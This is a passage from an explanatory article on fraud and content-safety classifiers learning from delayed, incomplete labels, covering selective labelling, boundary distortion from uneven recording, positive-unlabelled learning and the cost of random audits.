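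Training Llama Guard on local text reduced its misses from 58 to 8 and its false alarms from 14 to 1. Changing the threshold alone could not have reduced both. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new slang or another forum.

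## What does fraud detection show?

A bank usually can't tell from a payment record whether the cardholder authorised the payment, whereas a content moderator can label a post by reading it. The bank has to ask the cardholder or wait for a complaint. Banks therefore check a few suspicious payments and count the rest as legitimate unless a customer objects. If the classifier misses a kind of fraud, those payments can then enter the next training set labelled as legitimate. Statistical corrections help only if someone knows, or guesses correctly, which frauds go unrecorded. Random checks of approved payments measure the problem directly, but it takes many checks to find each fraud.

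### How a payment gets its label

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on one their industrial partner uses. Simple rules block the most obvious frauds, and a classifier scores the payments that get through. Investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards and label their recent payments as fraudulent or genuine. They can check only about 100 cards a day.

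Customers report some of the remaining frauds after reading their statements. After enough time, such as a month, the company counts every undisputed payment as genuine and adds it to the training data.

Fraud reports can take a while to arrive. In one real system, the company blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days, according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022). *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait for a label the "blind period" and warns that fraudsters can change their methods while their payments still look statistically normal.

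Some frauds never get a label, and their number is hard to estimate because they leave no record. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024) surveyed victims and found that 75 had discovered the fraud on a statement and 53 through a notification, but such a survey can't include anyone who never noticed they had been defrauded.

This process corrects false alarms more reliably than misses. A phone call exposes a false alarm, usually within a day, but a miss goes uncorrected unless the customer notices it. The labelling errors that remain are therefore mostly misses, as they are when a team rechecks only the cases labelled unsafe.

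### How a miss becomes evidence of safety

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 foreign purchases and 1,000 gift-card purchases every month, and can check 1,000 of these payments for fraud. Its past records are complete and show fraud in 3% of 1,000 foreign purchases and 2% of 1,000 gift-card purchases, so it checks all the foreign purchases. Then a new scheme raises the true fraud rate for gift-card purchases to 5%. Customers report one in five of these frauds, and the bank labels the rest genuine. Each month it retrains its model on all the labels so far.

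| Months since the scheme began | True risk, gift cards | Learned risk, gift cards | Gift-card frauds labelled genuine so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.5% | 40 |
| 2 | 5% | 1.3% | 80 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.25% | 120 |
| 6 | 5% | 1.1% | 240 |

The learned risk falls although the true risk has more than doubled. The bank keeps checking foreign purchases and finds 30 frauds a month, though the same effort on gift cards would find 50. It also records only 40 of the 80 frauds each month. Since the checks caught 30 of those 40, the miss rate appears to be 25%. The true miss rate is about 63%, because 50 of the 80 frauds escape the checks.

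If customers had reported every fraud, the learned risk for gift cards would have reached 3.5% after one month, and the bank would have switched its checks. With partial reporting, the bank eventually switches only if customers report more than 60% of the gift-card frauds. Training only on recent data makes things worse here, because the learned risk immediately drops to 1%.

By the formula for missed labels, a label-miss rate of 80% makes a threshold of 1% act like one of 5%. Here, though, the label-miss rate results from the bank's own earlier decisions, and it is zero for the payments the bank checks.

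### Seventy-five million card payments

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested ways of learning from such labels on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They simulated a team that checks 100 cards a day and gets all other labels a week later. The alert threshold in this design depends on how many cards the team can check, not on the harm from a missed fraud. If criminals use 300 cards in a day, at least 200 of those cards trigger no alert, however good the model is.

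The few fresh labels from investigators have little influence when pooled with millions of older labels that arrived late. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the late labels, then averaged their probabilities. This gave more precise alerts than pooling. To test how well the method adapted, they joined data from months that were far apart, so that payment patterns changed abruptly. After the change, the share of checked cards that had been defrauded fell by 7.7% of its earlier value with the combined method and by 12.5% with late labels alone.

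The classifier trained only on investigators' labels also gave more precise alerts than pooling did, but it was by far the worst at ranking all payments. It had learned to distinguish frauds from other suspicious payments, and its training data included few ordinary ones. Its success among the alerts is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects fraud elsewhere.

The usual correction for a guided search gives more weight to kinds of payment that are rarely checked. It made the alerts less precise, because the payments most likely to be fraudulent are also the most likely to be checked, so they got the least weight. The same correction worked when Dal Pozzolo and colleagues selected payments at random from those above €500.

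More recent work hasn't removed these difficulties. Han and Wu (2026), in *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, combined several models on a public set of 590,540 payments, of which 3.5% were labelled fraudulent. At the threshold they chose to maximise the F-score, the best combination caught 58% of the labelled fraud, and 71% of its flags were correct. The true miss rate may be higher than 42%, because that figure excludes unlabelled frauds.

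Han and Wu also added enough synthetic frauds to balance the classes. The three tree-based models and the best combination got worse, but a neural network called TabNet improved. The generator treated codes for cards, addresses and email domains as ordinary numbers, which may explain the worse results.

### Why uneven records bend the boundary

In the gift-card example, the bank's labels were complete for one kind of payment and mostly missing for the other. *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance* (Hosseininasab and Shugan, 2026) analyses this situation in general. In its example, small firms that go bankrupt vanish from the records while the survivors remain, so bankruptcy looks rarer among small firms than it is.

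Let r₁(x) be the chance that an unsafe case with measurements x gets into the records, and r₀(x) the chance for a safe case. Then

recorded log-odds = true log-odds + ln[r₁(x) / r₀(x)]

If the last term is the same everywhere, the boundary only shifts, and a new threshold or the correction for undersampling moves it back. If the term varies with x, different parts of the boundary move by different amounts, so it bends. A straight boundary rotates instead if the term changes steadily in one direction.

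Suppose customers report 90% of large frauds but only 10% of small ones. A payment with a true risk of 5% then has a learned risk of 4.5% if it is large and 0.5% if it is small. A threshold of 0.5% would catch the small payment, but it would also flag large payments with a true risk of only 0.56%. No single threshold treats equally risky payments alike. (Unreported frauds stay in the bank's data as genuine payments instead of vanishing, but when the risk is low, this has nearly the same effect on the odds.)

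An engineer who knew the reporting rates could correct each score, but Hosseininasab and Shugan prove that no one can determine those rates from the records alone. A recorded fraud rate of 0.5% could mean that the true rate is 0.5% and customers report every fraud, or that the true rate is 5% and they report one fraud in ten.

Standard corrections for imbalance can reinforce the gaps, because copying or blending the recorded frauds adds examples where there are already some and leaves the under-recorded regions nearly empty. Hosseininasab and Shugan propose using a decision tree to divide the cases into regions. They train one classifier per region, using that region's safe examples and all the unsafe examples, and average the classifiers. The many apparently safe cases in an under-recorded region therefore directly influence only one classifier.

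They tested this on eight public data sets with roughly balanced classes. They deleted 95% of the unsafe training examples, mostly those with low values of one measurement, but left the test data complete. The table shows the F-score, averaged over five types of classifier.

| Training method | F-score |
|---|---|
| Complete data | 95% |
| Damaged data, no correction | 34% |
| SMOTE | 45% |
| Class weights | 46% |
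| Average of classifiers trained on random balanced subsets | 57% |
| Regional method | 68% |

The boundary's shape may explain less of the advantage than the table suggests. All the methods ranked cases about equally well, and the test data had far more unsafe cases than the damaged training data, so a lower threshold could have improved the uncorrected classifiers too. When the deletions were random, the regional method was slightly worse than existing ones. An engineer can't tell from the records whether cases are missing at random, and so needs some other reason to suspect uneven recording.

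Classifiers trained on the incomplete data without correction scored higher in the well-recorded regions than classifiers trained on the complete data, but were far worse overall. An engineer who tested on a held-out part of the incomplete data would therefore tend to prefer the classifiers that had learned its gaps.

### Learning without safe labels

Another approach is to stop counting undisputed payments as genuine. *Positive–unlabelled learning* uses a set of known unsafe cases and a large unlabelled set that contains both kinds. It needs no safe labels because it can work out the errors on safe cases by subtraction. With π for prevalence,

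(1 − π) × false-alarm rate = share of all cases flagged − π × share of unsafe cases flagged

Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent, and a classifier flags 3% of all payments and 80% of the known frauds. Flagged frauds then make up 0.8% of all payments, and flagged genuine payments make up the other 2.2%, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 2.2%. Training applies the same subtraction to the penalties for errors. The engineer needs a separate estimate of how common fraud is, because the labels cover only the frauds that somebody found.

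The usual methods also assume that the known frauds are a random sample of all frauds. This assumption fails if people mainly find the obvious ones. In the example, the classifier might flag 80% of known frauds but only 40% of all frauds. The false-alarm rate would then be 2.6%, close to the estimate, but the miss rate would be 60% instead of 20%, so nearly all of the error would be in letting fraud through.

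In *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026) combine the subtraction with focal loss to handle unsafe cases that are rare and sometimes look safe. They prove that the estimate is unbiased if the known unsafe cases are a random sample. Otherwise, its bias depends on how closely a case's chance of being labelled is related to the penalties the model incurs on it. Focal loss doesn't remove this bias, but its emphasis on difficult examples may offset some of it, because people tend to overlook the same kinds of case.

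In tests on 14 public data sets, Zavitsanos and Paliouras hid the labels of three quarters of the unsafe training examples, mainly those most similar to safe ones. The same type of classifier then had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.18 when trained with every unlabelled case counted as safe, 0.50 when trained with the focused method, and 0.65 when trained with all the true labels.

Another test of the method used 47,086 annual reports from American companies, about 1% of them misstated. Misstatements can stay hidden for years. For each test year from 2003 to 2014, the models learned from the three previous years and could use only the misstatements already discovered. This hid about 40% of the misstatements in the training data, with the largest gaps in the most recent year. For the 2003 test, 80% of the misstatements from 2000 had been discovered, but only half of those from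 2002.

The test took as many reports from the top of each model's list as there were misstatements that year, and measured the share that were true misstatements. A neural network that treated unlabelled reports as correct scored 17.6%. With the focused method, the same network scored 19.1% and a tree-based classifier scored 20.0%. In a year with 100 misstatements, auditors who checked the top 100 reports would find about 19 or 20 misstatements instead of 18. The gain is much smaller than in the other tests, perhaps because the earlier network already used focal loss.

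### How much fresh evidence an approval needs

A bank that approves payments automatically wants to know what share of today's approvals are fraudulent. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that old labels and current scores can't guarantee any limit on this share. Two banks could have identical records until new labels arrive, even if all of today's approvals are fraudulent at one bank and none are at the other.

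A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how fast the fraud rate can change, as well as representative labels. Deng's framework works as follows:

1. Investigators check a random share of payments, including those that the system would approve.
2. When the labels arrive, the bank calculates an upper limit for the fraud rate below each candidate threshold.
3. It adds an allowance for change, equal to the average age of the labels times the largest daily rise it considers possible.
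4. It approves payments below the threshold automatically only if the total stays within its risk limit. People review the rest.

In one example from the same data that Han and Wu used, the bank allows at most 2% fraud among approved payments. It has 6,643 random checks with an average age of 15 days, and 85 of them found fraud, a rate of 1.3%. The upper limit of this estimate is 1.906%, which is below 2%, so the bank may approve payments automatically. That day it approves 2,777 of 3,267 payments and sends the other 490 to investigators, who also check 308 randomly chosen approved payments.

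That approval assumed no change. The margin below 2% was only 0.094 percentage points, so allowing for a rise of more than about 0.006 points a day would have ruled out this threshold. When Deng allowed for a rise of 0.05 points a day, the average share of payments that the system could approve fell from 84% to 5%. But in simulations where the true risk was slightly above the limit, an allowance half as large as needed led to wrong approvals up to 61% of the time, compared with 4% for a correct one.

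Randomly checking more payments can reduce the total number that people have to review. In this data set, people had to review 27% of all payments when 5% were randomly checked, 23% when 10% were, 30% when 20% were, and 38% when 30% were. At 5%, the evidence supported fewer automatic approvals, so more payments needed review. At 20% and above, the random checks took up much of the time.

Limiting the share of approved payments that are fraudulent does not limit the miss rate, which is the share of frauds that the system approves. On the day in the example, 41 of the approved payments were fraudulent. At the average fraud rate for the test period, the day's payments would have included about 120 frauds, so the system approved roughly a third of them. If only 0.2% of payments were fraudulent, a bank could meet the 2% limit by approving everything. The framework also measures fraud by the number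 of payments, not the amount of money. In another of Deng's data sets, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the payments approved.

Deng simulated the random checks by revealing labels already in the public data. A simulated check would therefore count an unreported fraud as a genuine transaction, whereas a phone call to the cardholder might have exposed it.

### What random audits cost

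Random audits of approved payments are the most direct test of whether a boundary is too permissive, because they can find fraud the classifier missed. They are expensive because such fraud is rare. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a month, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and its alerts catch half the fraud. About 0.1% of the remaining payments are then fraudulent. The table shows what the bank could conclude about its miss rate, which is actually 50%, from audits that found the average number of frauds.

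| Random audits | Frauds found | 95% range for the miss rate | Working days, at 100 checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 17% to 74% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 30 | 40% to 59% | 300 |

The audits also take investigators' time away from the alerts. If investigators replaced ten of their 100 daily alerts with random audits, the audits would find about one fraud every 100 days. If one in five of the skipped alerts was a fraud, investigators would miss two frauds a day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected investigators to ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine.

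*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) likewise argues that completely random labelling is impractical for any real system. It studies a compromise in which investigators use most of their checks on the riskiest payments and a few on exploration. It also describes labelling some payments as genuine without checking them, because fraud is so rare. At 0.2% prevalence, 1,000 payments labelled this way would include about two frauds on average, but they would include 50 if they all came from the gift-card purchases in the earlier example.

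Audits are much cheaper when the bank has an idea of where to look. In that example, 100 random checks of gift-card purchases would find about five frauds, whereas the learned risk implies only one or two. Hosseininasab and Shugan recommend collecting extra labels in regions where under-recording seems likely. The bank still needs a few audits everywhere else to find schemes that nobody suspects.

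An audit also has to establish whether fraud occurred. A phone call is often enough to check a card payment, but checking a company's accounts takes far more work, and an auditor can still miss a deliberately hidden misstatement.
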